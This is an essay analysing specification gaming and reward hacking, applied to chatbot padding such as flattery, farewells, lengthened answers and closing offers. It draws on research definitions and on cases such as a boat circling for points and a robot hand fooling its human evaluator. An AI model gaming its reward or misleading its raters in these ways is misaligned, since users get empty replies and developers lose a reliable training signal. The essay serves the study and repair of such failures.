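The standard example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

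In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the robot turned the red block upside down instead.

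*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes reward hacking similarly, as an "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Wang and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as near-synonyms.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects, which are harms that the objective doesn't account for. The boat's circling was reward hacking because it earned points, while the fires and collisions were side effects because they earned none. Padding can be either. Closing offers are reward hacking if the reward model scores any answer higher for ending with one, but a side effect if they spread only because they tend to accompany thorough answers.

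### Formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average reward score of a chatbot $\pi$, and $J_q(\pi)$ the average true quality of its answers. The score is hackable if there are two possible chatbots, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_r(\pi') > J_r(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_q(\pi') < J_q(\pi)$$

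In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score and lower the quality.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot that earns a reward only for cleaning the attic, although the bedroom and kitchen are equally worth cleaning. This reward is hackable because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which would leave the house cleaner. If the robot earned equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom, it could never earn more by leaving the house dirtier, even though the reward would still ignore the kitchen. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of a reward if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

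A reward score that gives points for compliments but doesn't count the reader's time fails this test. An empty compliment does almost nothing for the user, so even the half-second it takes to read can outweigh its value.

However, almost every score is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all possible ways of behaving, a score is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as true quality does, or if either the score or true quality never varies. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable score may never lead to hacking. The definition therefore shows only that padding could result from gaming.

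Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look at what training actually does. They require the score to correlate with true quality in the starting model's behaviour, which excludes scores that were never reasonable. Reward hacking then occurs when training on the score makes the chatbot worse than the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$J_q(\pi) < J_q(\pi_0)$$

They count training as hacking only if it leaves true quality below the starting model's, because they would not necessarily call a mediocre result hacking. In one experiment, they trained chatbots on a small reward model's scores and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. Training without a KL penalty, which discourages drifting from the starting model, lowered quality from 16.4 to 9.2 and so counts as hacking. With a well-chosen penalty, quality rose to 16.8.

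By this standard, a chatbot that becomes more accurate but also starts opening every answer with "Great question!" is not reward hacking, as long as the gain in accuracy outweighs the wasted words. The standard may be sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but it cannot be used to identify individual bad habits. Because a chatbot can be better overall and still game the score in its last sentence, it makes more sense to judge padding by comparing the trained chatbot's reply with the same reply minus the padding.

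### Testing four kinds of padding

Based on these definitions, padding is specification gaming if it meets three conditions:

- The padding itself raises the score.
- It does not help to achieve what the developer intended.
- Optimising the score caused the chatbot to add it.

The last condition rules out coincidence. If a programmer had written a program to circle the lagoon, it would have earned the same points, but nobody would say it had learned to exploit a loophole.

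| Kind of padding | Raises the score? | Fails to achieve the intended outcome? | Caused by optimising the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farewells from Meta's chatbot | Yes | Yes, when the user isn't leaving | Yes |
| Answers lengthened by a biased reward model | Yes | For part of the extra length | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably | Yes | Probably, at least in part |
| ChatGPT's closing offers | Unknown | Yes for teasers, varies for other offers | Unknown |

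The farewells are the clearest case of specification gaming. Han and colleagues found that the replies their heart model scored highest were often farewells. They wanted hearts to stand for user satisfaction, and a goodbye is unlikely to satisfy someone who has just said hello. Only the weight on hearts differed between the versions they compared, so optimising that score explains the increase in farewells. Han and colleagues call "Bye!" their "canonical hack" and say that such "friendliness hacks" limit how far they can train on hearts. Some of the extra farewells may have come when users were leaving, so not every "bye" in their count is necessarily gaming.

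For longer answers, the experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues are good evidence on both the score and the cause, but it is less clear how much of the extra length was useless. Much of it was probably padding, since on the WebGPT questions a chatbot trained only to reach a target length did nearly as well with about half as many words.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had tried to please users "in ways that were not intended", so its flattery was not the intended outcome. It is harder to tell whether flattery earned higher scores. The company suspects that thumbs-up clicks favoured agreeable replies, but it has not published the scores.

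OpenAI also thinks the update weakened a signal that had been restraining sycophancy, so GPT-4o's sycophancy may have another explanation. In the earlier numerical example, adding a thumbs score made compliments more common even though they still lowered the combined score. The remaining compliments were a habit of the starting model that training had not fully removed. They would not be specification gaming, because the chatbot lost points for them. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether something similar happened with GPT-4o.

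Nobody has reported whether ChatGPT's closing offers raise its score, and example answers or hidden instructions could also explain the habit. OpenAI also seems to want some kinds of offer and not others. It approved some closing questions in its *Model Spec*, but in March 2026 it set out to reduce teasers, including the phrase "I can tell you these three things that…". A teaser clearly fails to achieve what OpenAI says it wants, but an offer to make a table may achieve it.

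Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the upside-down Lego block to Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo that proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. An offer that teaches someone what a chatbot can do is closer to Move 37, even if the same wording would waste an expert's time.

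### What if people like the praise?

One objection is that the raters chose these replies, so a chatbot that flatters is only giving people what they want. This is a good objection if the preference reflects a real benefit. Most of the extra hearts for Meta's chatbot probably came from its warmer tone, and many of those users may have had a nicer conversation. Turning a 55–45 preference into a near-constant habit doesn't prove that the chatbot gamed the score either, because if a compliment makes every answer slightly better, the chatbot should include one every time.

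The objection is weaker when people's choices do not measure what the developer wants to know. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator into approving what looked like a successful grasp.

Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that cleans offices. The designer may want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but checking this after every training attempt would take too long. It is quicker to check whether the user seems happy on first seeing the office. A rater who compares two chatbot replies is giving something like that first impression. Someone who has read fifty closing offers in a week can judge much better whether they are welcome.

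### What if the company wants the behaviour?

Another objection is that a company may want longer conversations. Closing offers would then do what the company intended, so they would not be specification gaming. The definition depends on the designer's intentions, so it doesn't cover cases where the designer's aims conflict with the user's.

Developers sometimes add praise on purpose. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5 to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often after users complained that it felt cold. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. These phrases may well be padding, but the update did what OpenAI wanted. Users who dislike them disagree with OpenAI's aims, and fixing a reward model would not settle that disagreement.

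The objection does not work for Meta's farewells. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with users returning. When the share of replies that got a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were about 8% higher. Meta evidently wanted to keep its users, and saying goodbye to people who have just arrived seems unlikely to help.

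A company that picks the candidate models people use most could also end up with teasers that nobody there wanted. Usage then serves as the score, and the company optimises for it by choosing among models. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include many parts of the development process, so this would arguably still be specification gaming.

### What if the chatbot copied the habit?

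If a chatbot learned to make closing offers by imitating example answers, it did not game a reward score, because it was trained to reproduce those answers and they contained the offers. OpenAI's article on the boat race suggested learning from human demonstrations as a way to avoid faulty rewards, since most people would try to finish the course. This approach works less well for chatbots if the people or models writing the demonstrations also add padding.

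But reinforcement learning usually follows imitation and can make a copied habit more common. In the earlier example, the share of answers with a closing offer rose from 10% to 45%. Imitation could explain the original 10%, but the reward score caused the rise, which could be specification gaming.

The habit might also have started as gaming in an older model whose answers became training examples for the new one. Correcting the new model's reward score would then leave the copied habit in place unless the corrected score also penalised it.

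### Gaming without intention

None of these definitions requires the model to intend anything, although the word "gaming" suggests cunning. Amodei and colleagues write that from the agent's point of view, a loophole is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, whatever the reason for their high scores, so Meta's chatbot did not have to know that hearts existed to say goodbye more often.

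Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the specification and not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They add that a better algorithm can make a slightly wrong specification more of a problem, because it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. In the case of padding, a better algorithm could produce compliments that are more personal and that users are less likely to recognise as empty.

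A system can also raise its score by changing what people want. In another of their examples, a traffic system could satisfy drivers by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded whenever users accept its offers could learn to make them curious about things it can easily provide, again without any plan to manipulate them. The Chorus user who accepted an offer of cat jokes after declining further help shows how little prompting this can take.

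### Where the error lies and what to repair

Calling padding specification gaming identifies a mismatch between the score and the intended outcome, but not the source of that mismatch. Lambert lists several possible sources of error, including a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences and one that fits its training data too closely. Lambert separately questions how well hired raters' judgements can represent what users want, and considers it an open question which of these errors cause the failures people notice.

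Sometimes people's choices are sound but the reward model predicts them inaccurately. The WebGPT reward model, for instance, exaggerated people's slight preference for longer answers. In such cases, a developer can keep the human judgements and fix the reward model, perhaps by training it on pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

In other cases the reward model predicts people's choices correctly, but people misjudge what helps them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies as better, although those replies left them less willing to repair a relationship. A more accurate reward model would reproduce this mistake more closely. To fix this, the developer would have to change how it collects judgements, perhaps by asking people again after a week or showing raters the whole conversation.

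A company can also choose the wrong goal, even if the judgements and the reward model are accurate. Users who left a heart at the end of a pleasant chat weren't mistaken, and the heart model predicted changes in the rate of hearts well. The company's mistake was treating a heart as a sign that the reply had been good, and more data about hearts would not fix that.

Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. Suppose that an early goodbye loses 0.5 points on helpfulness and gains 2 on hearts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total changes by

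$$0.7 \times (-0.5) + 0.3 \times 2 = +0.25$$

so the goodbye wins. If it falls below a minimum helpfulness score, the hearts no longer count and it loses. A goodbye to a user who is leaving would still pass.

Commentators disagree about what went wrong with GPT-4o. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* blames the human feedback, arguing that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and A/B tests will inevitably favour sycophancy. OpenAI's statement of 29 April 2025 suggests that the company chose the wrong goal. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly argues that the system learned to please customers immediately, whether or not this really helped them.

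These readings are hard to separate because a thumbs-up can mean different things. A user who clicks it to say that bad advice was useful has misjudged the advice, and better-informed judgements would help. But if the click means that the user enjoyed the reply, the user is right, and the mistake is to train on the click as though it measured usefulness. That calls for a different signal or a lower weight on this one.

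A developer can find out which stage to fix by counting a specific habit, such as closing offers, after imitation training, after reinforcement learning, and with the system prompt in place. If the habit is already common after imitation training, the example answers need editing. If it appears only with the system prompt, changing the prompt may be enough. General quality tests are a poor substitute for these counts because, according to OpenAI, problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

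Another possible fix is to limit how far training moves the chatbot from its starting model, but this is poorly suited to padding. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much more steeply for replies that the starting model would almost never write. In their chatbot experiment, quality reached 16.9 with the new penalty and 16.8 with the KL penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The new penalty is good at preventing nonsense, but the starting model may already write polite closing offers often. Either penalty would have to be very strong to keep those offers from spreading, and would then also hold back useful changes.
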